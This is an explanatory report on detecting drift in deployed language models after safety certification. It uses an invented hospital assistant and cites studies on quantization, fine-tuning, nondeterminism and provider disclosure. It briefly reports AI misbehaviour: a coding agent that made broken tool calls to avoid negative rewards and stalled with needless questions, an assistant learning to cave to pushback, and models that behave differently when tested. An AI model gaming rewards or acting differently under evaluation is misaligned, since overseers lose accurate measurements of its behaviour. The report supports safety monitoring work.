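# Monitoring deployed language models for drift after safety certification

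## What is certified and what is deployed

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies and public bodies put these models into products that answer customers, patients and citizens, and somebody usually tests the product for safety before release. The tests produce a document that reports results for one system on one date. Over the months or years that the product then stays in service, its supplier changes parts of it, different people start to use it, and attackers find new ways around its defences. Drift is a lasting change in the system or its conditions of use that could make a test result false. Monitoring for drift means watching the live product for signs of such a change.

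### Certificates and findings

A certificate here is any dated statement by a developer, an auditor or an authority that a system met stated safety criteria in tests. Few are called certificates. For general-purpose models, the most common form is the system card, a report that a developer publishes alongside a new model. An outside evaluator's report or a regulator's approval, whatever its legal form, can also serve as a certificate. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that regulators typically assess compliance once, at the start, and assume that the supplier will keep serving the same model.

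A certificate depends on separate validation findings, each consisting of a result and the tests, conditions and figure that support it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains dozens. In one, the model withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents that the model reads. Others cover harmful requests, images and users under 18, and the security company Gray Swan took part in some of the robustness tests. An error in one finding does not necessarily invalidate the others. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI corrected the card's figures on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because it had run that test with a wrong setting, but the prompt-injection result was unaffected.

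### A hospital assistant

The running example is an invented assistant that a hospital uses to answer patients' written messages. It explains appointments and medicines, and it passes anything urgent to a nurse. The assistant received its certificate on 1 March, based on four findings. The testers examined the complete assistant, as patients would use it, and sent each test message once.

| Finding | What the testers sent or checked | Result |
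|---|---|---|
| A | 400 harmful requests | The assistant refused 388 (97%) |
| B | 1,000 answers about medication | 8 had a dose error (0.8%) |
| C | 300 messages describing an emergency | The assistant passed all 300 to a nurse |
| D | 200 known jailbreak prompts | The input filter stopped 190 (95%) |

A jailbreak prompt is a message written to trick a model into giving help that it would normally refuse. The certificate also includes a scope limit, E, which applies to its four results. Every test patient was an adult writing in English, so none of the results covers a fourteen-year-old or a message in Polish.

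### The layers of a served model

The hospital's patients use a system made up of the model and other parts, and a change in any part can change the answer they get.

The lowest layer of a deployed system is the model's weights, often billions of numbers that a developer sets by training. The model uses them to compute a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. Further training changes the weights.

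Numerical precision is how many digits the computer uses to store and multiply those numbers. The company that hosts a model can lower the precision to save memory and money, without any retraining. The choice of format can have a large effect on the text. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six small models in two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, with the same hardware and prompts. The outputs differed for between 49% and 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the benchmark. Different wording is not necessarily less safe, but a test in one format examines a slightly different system from the one that runs in the other. Customers often cannot find out which format they get. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that Together AI offered the open model gpt-oss-120b in a stated 4-bit format, while its competitor Groq offered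 the same model without disclosing the precision.

Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's scores. Reasoning settings control how much reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five reasoning levels, from "low" to "max". A safety test at "max" is weak evidence about a product that runs at "low" to save money.

The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message. The hospital's might tell the assistant never to suggest a dose that is missing from the patient's record. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chat product, made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API (the interface other programs use to call the model) with no system prompt. The same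 weights can therefore produce different figures for a finding like A, depending on the system prompt.

Input and output filters are separate classifiers that check incoming messages and outgoing answers. They can be the only difference between two products. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes these two Anthropic models as the same underlying model, with classifiers added to Fable. Filters can also differ by host. Microsoft's Azure service turns on content filtering by default for OpenAI models, as Abraham and Bucknall note, but OpenAI's own API does not have that filter.

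Retrieval is a search step that fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. The hospital's assistant fetches the patient's medication list and pages from a drug reference. If a pharmacist edits the reference, the answer about a dose can change even though the model hasn't, and finding B is then about a different text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, do not count this as repeating the test, because the model received a different input.

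Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a web search or, in the hospital, the alert that summons a nurse. Finding C depends on that alert. If the IT department renamed the alert function and the model still called it by the old name, the model would fail all 300 messages, even if it recognised every heart attack.

Routing decides which model gets each request. Operators use it to save money, handle busy periods or improve safety. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over when the model's classifiers detect cybersecurity work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers ran into this on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. They reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and that the service switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log event, not in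 the response itself. The testers compared models twice, once on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone and once on the mixed ones.

The validated configuration is the combination of all these layers as they stood when the testers made the findings: weights, numerical precision, sampling and reasoning settings, system prompt, filters, retrieval, tools and routing. The certificate applies to that combination. Saying "the model passed" would misdescribe at least two of the hospital's four findings, because D measures a filter and C depends on a working tool.

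The hospital and its supplier each control part of the configuration. The hospital writes the system prompt and maintains the drug reference. The supplier controls the weights and may control the precision, the routing and some of the filters. It can change the parts it controls without asking the hospital.

Findings within one certificate can also come from different configurations. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards that surround it in production, to see how the model behaves unaided. It ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. Both choices are reasonable, but the jailbreak figure is not comparable with a later measurement on the live product, which includes the safeguards. Comparing the two would make the effect of the safeguards look like drift.

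### Aliases and snapshots

An application selects a model by sending a name to the supplier. Some names are aliases, which the supplier can point to a new version at any time. Others are snapshot names, which are meant to always refer to the same version.

The model behind an alias can change often. The name chat-latest refers to the model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records its release on 28 May 2026 and updates on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. An application that used the name throughout would have had four versions in under five months without any change to its own code. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat in nineteen months. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" name such as gemini-flash-latest. It advises most production applications to use a specific stable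 model, which "usually" does not change.

A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version. The next name in the series, claude-sonnet-4-6, has the same form but is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its snapshot names with that generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls the confusion a common misconception. OpenAI's documentation is even less precise. Its page for *chat-latest* includes the company's standard statement that snapshots "lock in a specific version of the model", but lists only chat-latest itself below it.

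A hospital that wants its certificate to last should use a snapshot name, although the name doesn't fix the whole system. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a snapshot name stay the same, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally alter behaviour. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault in the way GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images. The models handled images better afterwards under the same names, and the company advised customers who rely on images to rerun their evaluations. At present, outsiders mostly cannot confirm that a name still leads to the certified system. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit of 13 providers' public documents, found none that fully connected the two.

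### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Even if the configuration does not change, the same message sent twice can get two different answers, so a monitor that flagged every difference as drift would keep raising false alarms.

Most of the variation is deliberate. The model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how far the draw favours the top score:

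$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With only two candidate tokens, scored 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an unlikely token chosen early can change the rest of the answer.

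A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, a setting that should in theory make its output deterministic. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and returned 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

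The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can determine which one is chosen. A patient's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two versions.

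Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always taking the top-scoring token. For one small reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across the combinations with a standard deviation of up to 9%. In 32-bit precision the variation nearly disappeared. Customers of a hosted model cannot choose the chips, batch size or precision, and OpenAI does not even accept custom temperature values for GPT-6 Astra.

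This variation matters for a safety certificate because it can change whether a model complies with a harmful request, as well as how it words the response. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% did, though some of that came from the labelling model's own inconsistency. Labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and least for requests about self-harm, so the instability occurs mainly where the rule itself is unclear. The models are small by current standards, and larger ones may be more consistent.

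Finding A is based on one answer to each of 400 requests. If the testers sent the same requests to the unchanged assistant again, they should not expect exactly 388 refusals or the same 12 failures. If the answers are independent, the number of refusals would have a standard deviation of at most about 3.4 from random variation, and much less if most requests get the same verdict every time. A second count of 385 refusals would be no evidence that anything had changed.

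## Why a certificate describes only one moment

Suppose the hospital's director asks on 1 October whether the assistant still refuses harmful requests. The certificate's 97% figure comes from tests in March, so the hospital would have to infer the assistant's current behavior from seven-month-old results. The certificate contains no evidence about the months since.

### The argument

The argument against simply reusing the old figure has three premises:

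1. A finding records how one configuration answered one set of inputs, under one method of scoring, on one date.
2. The finding supports a claim about a later date only if four conditions hold. The configuration is the same. The users and their requests are similar to those in the tests. The attacks that people know of and the standard of acceptable behaviour have not moved. The system behaves in use as it does in tests.
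3. Each condition can fail without the people who rely on the certificate hearing about it.

It follows that a certificate alone cannot show that its findings still hold. Somebody has to check the conditions or measure again.

Finding A is that the configuration of 1 March refused 388 of 400 specific requests, by the testers' definition of a refusal. That will always be true, but the director wants to know whether the model now in use would refuse requests that nobody has sent yet.

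The claim that the model now refuses 97% of the requests may still be true after a condition fails. If the supplier replaced the weights, the new model might also refuse 97%, but the March test would be weak evidence that it does.

The conditions can stop holding without the hospital being told. The supplier can change a filter under the same model name, patients can start asking about a new weight-loss drug, and a jailbreak can circulate for weeks in a private forum. A medicines regulator might halve the maximum dose of a painkiller and publish the decision, but it would not write to whoever keeps the hospital's certificate. If 30 of the 1,000 answers behind finding B gave the old maximum, the same answers would now contain 38 dose errors instead of 8. The match between tests and use can also fail from the first day. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition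 Drift in Language Models* that a model that treats test-like questions differently from real ones can defeat any measurement of behaviour.

### How small a change can matter

A safety finding is tied to one exact configuration because even small changes to a model can alter its safety results. Experiments have shown this for two routine changes, fine-tuning and lowering numerical precision.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually to improve it at a particular task. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After one pass through the data, the share of replies with the most harmful score rose from 5.5%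 to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

Newer models have shown the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, including versions the researchers had given extra training in refusing. Fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from between 0% and 7% to between 60% and 86%. The fine-tuned models seem to have kept the ability to recognise a harmful request but lost the last step, which turns recognition into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activity from a model before fine-tuning into its fine-tuned version restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusing. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the success rate of harmful requests down to 0%.

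Attack success depended heavily on the training method. With LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, attack success was between 0.1% and 24.5% after 100 examples and between 9% and 59% after 5,000.

The choice of harmless examples matters too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary datasets, and both models became more harmful after training on either one. When they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, most of the effect disappeared, so the harm seems to come from the new content rather than from training itself. They also repeated each run with different random seeds, and in the most extreme case the same training setup produced one model that fulfilled 73% of harmful requests and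 another that fulfilled 82%. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when training a model on good answers to harmless requests it wrongly refuses also makes it comply with harmful ones. A supplier trying to make an over-cautious medical assistant refuse less might choose very similar examples.

The evidence on medical fine-tuning is mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety in multi-turn conversations, compared two medical models with the general models they were built from. The smaller medical model had a safety score of 4.50, against 5.60 for its general counterpart, and the larger scored 4.85 against 6.40. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. One family of medical models was consistently safer than its general counterparts, but several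 others were less safe.

Quantization lowers the precision of a model's weights. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies on identical prompts. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 18.0% of cases and its 4-bit copy in 24.2%. In the other test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply themselves. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not simply safer. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

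Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. Random errors as large as the rounding errors shifted the results in both directions, and their effects averaged close to zero, so the original shifts came from the specific pattern of the rounding errors. Even with the rounding errors halved, Llama-3.2-3B complied 5.8 points less often, although a standard measure of how well it predicts text barely changed.

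General quality checks cannot replace safety tests. Kadadekar (2026) reached this conclusion in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* after comparing 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In formats with five or more bits per weight, refusals counted by an AI judge changed by less than three points.

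The two quantization studies found different results in at least one case. Kadadekar's copy of Llama-3.2-3B in a common 4-bit format called AWQ had a refusal rate 23 points lower than the original's, while Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no significant change. The studies used different prompts, and Kaya notes that each build has its own rounding errors, so audits of two builds of the same model can produce different results. A customer therefore can't assume that a reassuring result for one 4-bit copy applies to another.

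Most of these experiments used small open models, and none measured how often a supplier's ordinary update does such damage. But they show that a customer cannot rule out damage just because a change sounds minor.

### Kinds of drift and three things that resemble it

Drift can take three forms. System change is a change in the configuration, and input drift is a change in the users or their requests. The third form is a change of threat or standard, in which attackers learn something new or the definition of a good answer changes. A gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use is drift only if it opens after certification. If it opens with a new model version, for example, it is a system change. If the gap already existed at certification, the finding never described real use.

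A later result can also differ from the certificate even when neither the system nor its use has changed. The cause may be random noise, a change in the scorer, or a mistake in the original finding.

| What has happened | Example at the hospital | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| System change | The supplier switches to a 4-bit copy | The original 400 requests get fewer refusals than noise can explain |
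| Input drift | More patients ask about their children | The original tests give the old results, but recent messages no longer resemble the test messages |
| Change of threat | A new jailbreak circulates | The filter still stops 190 of the old 200 prompts and misses the new one |
| Change of standard | A regulator lowers a maximum dose | The assistant's answers are the same, but the correct answer is different |
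| Random noise | The assistant refuses 385 requests instead of 388 | Repeated tests of an unchanged system differ by as much |
| Scorer drift | A new version of the AI judge counts partial answers as compliance | The new judge also gives a different count for the stored answers from March |
| Finding wrong from the start | The judge missed harmful answers in March | People who reread the March answers get a different count |

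Noise can change the verdicts on many individual prompts while barely moving the overall rate. Kaya also tested 8-bit copies, which predicted text practically as well as the originals. The judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rate moved by at most 1.2 points. On finding A's 400 requests, 10% would be 40 changed verdicts, and a hospital would learn nothing by investigating each one. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and a real change has to exceed it.

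An AI judge does not have to be accurate to detect a change. Kaplan argues that a bias cancels out if it is the same before and after, unless the judge cannot detect any of the change in behaviour. The argument fails if the judge has changed. If the hospital's testers accessed the judge through an alias and its supplier updated the model behind it in July, the new judge could be stricter and count 372 refusals where the old one counted 388.

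A stable judge has the opposite weakness, because it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. In the test with supplied openings, Kaya's judge labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, compared with 38.3% under human labelling. Much of the gap came from replies that the test had cut off at 128 tokens. The judge tended to count only replies that already contained harmful content, while Kaya, who did the labelling, also counted those that had clearly begun to deliver it. A certificate with the judge's figure would have been wrong on the day it was issued, and later tests with the same judge would have shown no change. OpenAI's mistaken HealthBench setting was also an error of this type, and monitoring for change would not have exposed it.

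### Practical drift

Operators, as well as suppliers, change deployed systems, often in steps that seem too small to justify a new test. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) describe this process in aviation as practical drift, a gradual departure from the level of risk that an authority approved. It begins when operators make small, initially harmless trades between safety and performance. Safety margins shrink, but nothing visibly goes wrong, so the system appears as safe as before.

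Denney and Pai give the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the runway's centre line. Several safeguards keep it from straying off the side, the last of which is emergency braking. On a large runway in good weather, an operator who wants to handle more traffic might let the aircraft stray further from the line, or wait longer before disengaging a faulty camera system. The aircraft can then enter states that were ruled out in its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe. Denney and Pai compare this to driving at the speed of the surrounding traffic when everyone is over the limit. This is generally riskier, though not always unsafe, and the drivers are not trying to subvert the rules.

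A clean record does little to rule out practical drift when accidents are rare. Denney and Pai use a target of one departure from the runway per million taxi operations. If looser margins made the risk ten times higher, an operator would still have a 90% chance of completing 10,000 operations without an aircraft leaving the runway.

The hospital's system could drift in the same way. In April the IT department relaxes the input filter, which has been blocking genuine questions about overdoses. In June it shortens the system prompt to speed up replies, and in August it lowers the reasoning level to save money. After each change somebody reruns the 400 requests and sees no clear difference from the previous run. Suppose each change lowers the refusal rate by one percentage point. Random variation between two runs can have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so no single drop would stand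 out, but six would take the rate from 97% to 91%. The hospital would see the fall only by comparing each run with the approved result of 1 March.

### Three hard cases

If a new jailbreak appears in May while every layer of the assistant stays the same, the drift is a change of threat. Finding D is still true of its 200 prompts, but the hospital relied on it for a broader claim, that the filter stops most of the jailbreaks people try. If 40% of attempts in October used the new method and it always worked, the filter would stop 57% of attempts instead of 95%. The weakness existed in March, but nobody knew how to exploit it then, and the danger to patients depends on both the weakness and that knowledge.

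Switching off a model's reasoning also leaves the weights unchanged, but it is still a system change because the reasoning setting is part of the validated configuration. Kaplan found that one fine-tuned model gave many of its harmful answers only when reasoning was off.

In September the hospital opens the assistant to patients aged 14 to 17. The findings remain true because scope limit E already excludes these patients, but the hospital can no longer apply them to all its patients. Finding B shows why a new test is necessary. Advice to take aspirin for a headache is ordinary for most adults but bad for a fourteen-year-old. This change is input drift, and the hospital knows when it started because it decided to make the change. If teenagers had instead begun to write from their parents' accounts, the drift would have been the same, but nobody at the hospital would have known when it started.

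### Models that learn from their users

Nearly everything so far assumes that a model stays the same between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts this with continual learning, in which a model's weights change while people use it. Remembering a patient's name or fetching a document is different because it changes only what the model reads. An operator can delete a harmful document but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

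The Oxford authors imagine a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. It refuses to explain a security flaw, and a user replies that the request is for legitimate testing. Most people who push back this way are telling the truth, so over thousands of conversations the assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies the user. Its refusals weaken even though nobody has attacked it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that malicious users could cause such drift on purpose. It explains that most current language models are static because learning new tasks tends to damage old skills.

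Some narrower products already learn while in use. According to Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, its coding agent Composer gets a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) about every five hours, trained on users' interactions with the previous one. At that rate, Composer could go through almost 150 versions in a month. It has also learned unwanted habits. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, the model made broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

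In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed this process over longer periods, using two very small models and simulated users in 127 simulated working lives of up to a year. Each night, the software fine-tuned the model on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also tried using a separate model to judge the work from users' reactions. One version counted polite thanks as success, and the model being trained collapsed after the first night of training in three of five lives. In a customer-service test where customers could not see whether their request had gone through, 80% of the training examples were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Similarly, few patients can tell that a dose is wrong, and many will say thank you.

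Interpreting users' reactions more skilfully would not fully solve the problem. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that learns from users' next messages and ignores irrelevant ones, but states that the method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from hostile feedback.

A system like this is designed to change, so it cannot meet the condition that its configuration stays the same. A certificate could cover a single checkpoint, which might be out of date the same day, or it could cover the updating process, with tests that every new checkpoint must pass. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of large models, requires evaluators to establish what has changed since the starting checkpoint as well as how capable the result is. The Oxford initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from its evaluated state before it must be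 evaluated again, though it describes none of its proposals as fully developed.

### Objections

A certificate can become outdated even if the model's weights are frozen. The weights are only one part of the configuration, and patients, attackers and medical standards can change outside it. The Oxford initiative comes close to denying this when it treats the evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next version. The length of a conversation can also matter. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies fell from nearly all in the opening turns to roughly 45% by the eleventh. The hospital's testers sent each message on its own, so if patients started to hold long conversations with the assistant, finding A would describe a situation that had become rare.

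Pinning a version by using a snapshot name is not enough to prevent drift. It should at least prevent a planned replacement of the weights, but the layers around them can still change, and so can the patients. Pinning can also leave a model more vulnerable to new threats, because a pinned model doesn't receive the training that would make it resist a new jailbreak.

Every product certificate has this limit. A car's brakes can fail the day after an inspection, but inspections are still useful. Mechanics know roughly how fast brake pads wear, so they can choose a sensible interval between inspections. Kaya's experiments give no such guide for language models, since a change too small to show up in an ordinary quality check moved refusals by almost six points. Unlike brake pads, language models also face attackers searching for ways around their safeguards. The comparison supports monitoring,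 because industries with durable products do not rely on the first certificate alone. Denney and Pai describe how aviation tracks hazards and measures safety performance for as long as a system is in service.

### What an old certificate is still worth

An old certificate is still evidence. A hospital choosing between an assistant with a seven-month-old certificate and one that nobody has tested should normally prefer the tested one. Many changes do no measurable harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift at 4 bits, and none of Kaya's 8-bit copies had a clear change in its overall rate. A failed condition is therefore a reason to test again, and the new test may well confirm the old result.

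The findings in one certificate also age at different speeds. If a finding has a chance $h$ of becoming false in any given month, the chance that it is still true after $n$ months is

$$P(\text{still true}) = (1-h)^n$$

Suppose $h$ is 2% for finding A, which depends mostly on the model, and 10% for finding D, which depends on what attackers invent. By 1 October, seven months after the tests, A would have an 87% chance of still being true and D a 48% chance. These rates are invented, but when findings go out of date at different speeds, one expiry date for the whole certificate makes little sense. Proof that the supplier had changed nothing since March would make the hospital considerably more confident in A, but only slightly more confident in D.

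## Checking whether the certified system is still the one being served

The March findings apply in October only if the hospital's assistant still has the configuration that the testers examined. The hospital can check this by looking at records, such as version names and changelogs, or by comparing the system's March outputs with its current ones. Both kinds of evidence can show that the system changed, but not whether the change made it safer or less safe.

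### The layers the hospital controls

The hospital can determine exactly whether its own layers have changed. When the testers finish, it should write a configuration manifest, a dated list of everything it has set: the model name it requests, the reasoning level, the filter settings, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the pages of the drug reference. For long texts, it can store a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a different one.

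A script could then recompute the hashes and compare the settings every night. It would have recorded each of the IT department's small changes between April and August on the night it happened. Some mismatches will be routine. If a pharmacist corrects the drug reference every week, its hash will change each time, and the hospital will need a rule for deciding which corrections matter to finding B.

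The hospital has no copy of the supplier's weights or routing rules, so it cannot hash them and depends on what the supplier discloses about them.

### What suppliers disclose

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, a survey of how AI companies document changes to deployed models. A silent update is a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour and that the supplier does not publicly disclose. An undisclosed change to a filter counts, even if the weights stay the same.

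The Scorecard covers nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts that serve models from several developers, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs and the link between safety tests and served versions. One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so we don't know how closely two raters would agree. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

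| What an outsider can find | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| A dated or numbered version name in the API | 9 |
| Safety results expressed as figures | 7 |
| Documentation of a name that customers can pin | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 |
| The exact snapshot that the safety tests examined | 1 |
| A way to match an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies publish detailed safety results but provide no way to check whether the version now in service is the one they evaluated. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not match its names to the dated ones, so a customer cannot tell which dated version produced the results.

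Anthropic is the company that names the snapshot it tested, but Abraham and Bucknall consider even this a partial success. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the card's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards.

The supplier writes the version name returned with each response, and the customer cannot check which weights, system prompt and filters produced that response. Better naming would therefore not fill the last row of the table.

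*The name is not the model*, an experiment from June 2026, illustrates how much behavior can vary under one model name. Its author sent the same 100 harmful requests to a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both directly through Google and through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. The system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible. A panel of 11 AI graders judged 57% of the answers from OpenRouter harmful and 12% of those from Google. The author later compared two routes within OpenRouter that both reported the same dated version. One complied with 25 requests that the other refused, and the reverse never happened.

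Compliance on the dated version also fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days. The test covered one model and took a single answer to each request. Between the first two runs, 36 of 100 verdicts changed, even though the number of compliant answers stayed at 57. The results show that large gaps can occur under one version name, but not how common they are.

Changelogs are the other public record. Eight of the nine companies keep one, but the entries mostly cover new models and prices. Fewer than half document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and only two mark changes relevant to safety. Seven of the companies also run a chatbot, but none discloses which snapshot it uses. A regulator who tests the chatbot therefore learns little about the API version that a hospital has built on.

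The hosts disclose even less about numerical precision. Of the seven, only Together AI states it for the models it serves, which shows that hosts could publish such details if they wanted to.

Contracts can restrict customers and researchers who want to measure a model themselves. Six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere, which has the highest percentage score on the Scorecard, explicitly forbids using its service for benchmarking. The other five prohibit building competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that such clauses could extend to benchmarks. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A company is unlikely to enforce these terms against a hospital checking its own supplier, but a research group that publishes comparisons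 has more reason to worry.

### What a changelog can tell a customer

DeepSeek's *Change Log*, one of the fuller public records of model upgrades, gives a date for each of the ten upgrades behind the alias deepseek-chat up to December 2025. The upgrades came at irregular intervals. The alias switched to V3 only sixteen days after the previous upgrade, and in September 2025 it switched twice in eight days.

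In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias to V4-Flash and announced that it would discontinue the old name on 24 July. The new name, deepseek-v4-flash, includes a version number, so it looks like a snapshot name. But on 31 July DeepSeek began serving a retrained model under that name, with the same architecture and size. On 10 September it retired that model too and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash, so a customer who had used the new name since April would then have been on a third model.

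DeepSeek announced each of these updates with a date. A hospital could have learned from the log when to retest, but not whether finding A still held. The 31 July entry lists nine benchmark scores, mostly for coding and other multi-step computer tasks, and none measures whether the model refuses harmful requests.

### Hashes of a served model

A host can also give customers an identifier that depends on the model's contents. Replicate, a host in the Scorecard, identifies each version of a model by a 64-character string, which Abraham and Bucknall describe as a content hash and the strongest link they found between a name and a model. Customers can request a specific version, and the response includes the string. A tester who wrote down the string in March could request the same version in October.

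This protection has a gap, because customers can call Replicate's "official models" by name alone, without a version string. According to Replicate's *Official models*, the company keeps these models updated to the latest version, so they offer the convenience of an alias and carry the same risk.

A hash from a host is also weaker evidence than one the hospital computes itself. The hospital never sees the files, so it has to trust the host to report the right string. Even a correct hash covers only the files that went into it. If a filter runs on a separate server, the host could change the filter without changing the model's hash.

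*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* used a stricter standard than the Scorecard's, and all 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) failed it. The standard required a provider's public documents to identify the version that was safety-tested, show customers which version is answering them, and explain which changes in behaviour lead to new tests or narrow the old safety claims.

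The auditors also ran four small probes of live systems. One covered responses that steer a user towards something safer without refusing. Another compared DeepSeek V3 as served by different providers. A third varied the language of the request within a single deployment, and the last repeated deterministic probes over 30 days. The auditors found that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the serving context, the language and the date. They could not attribute the differences to a particular cause, because no public record tied the systems to specific versions.

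### Comparing two samples of answers

If the hospital lacks trustworthy records, it can still compare the model's answers from March and October. Even an unchanged model varies its wording, so a useful test has to measure whether answers from different months differ more than answers from the same month.

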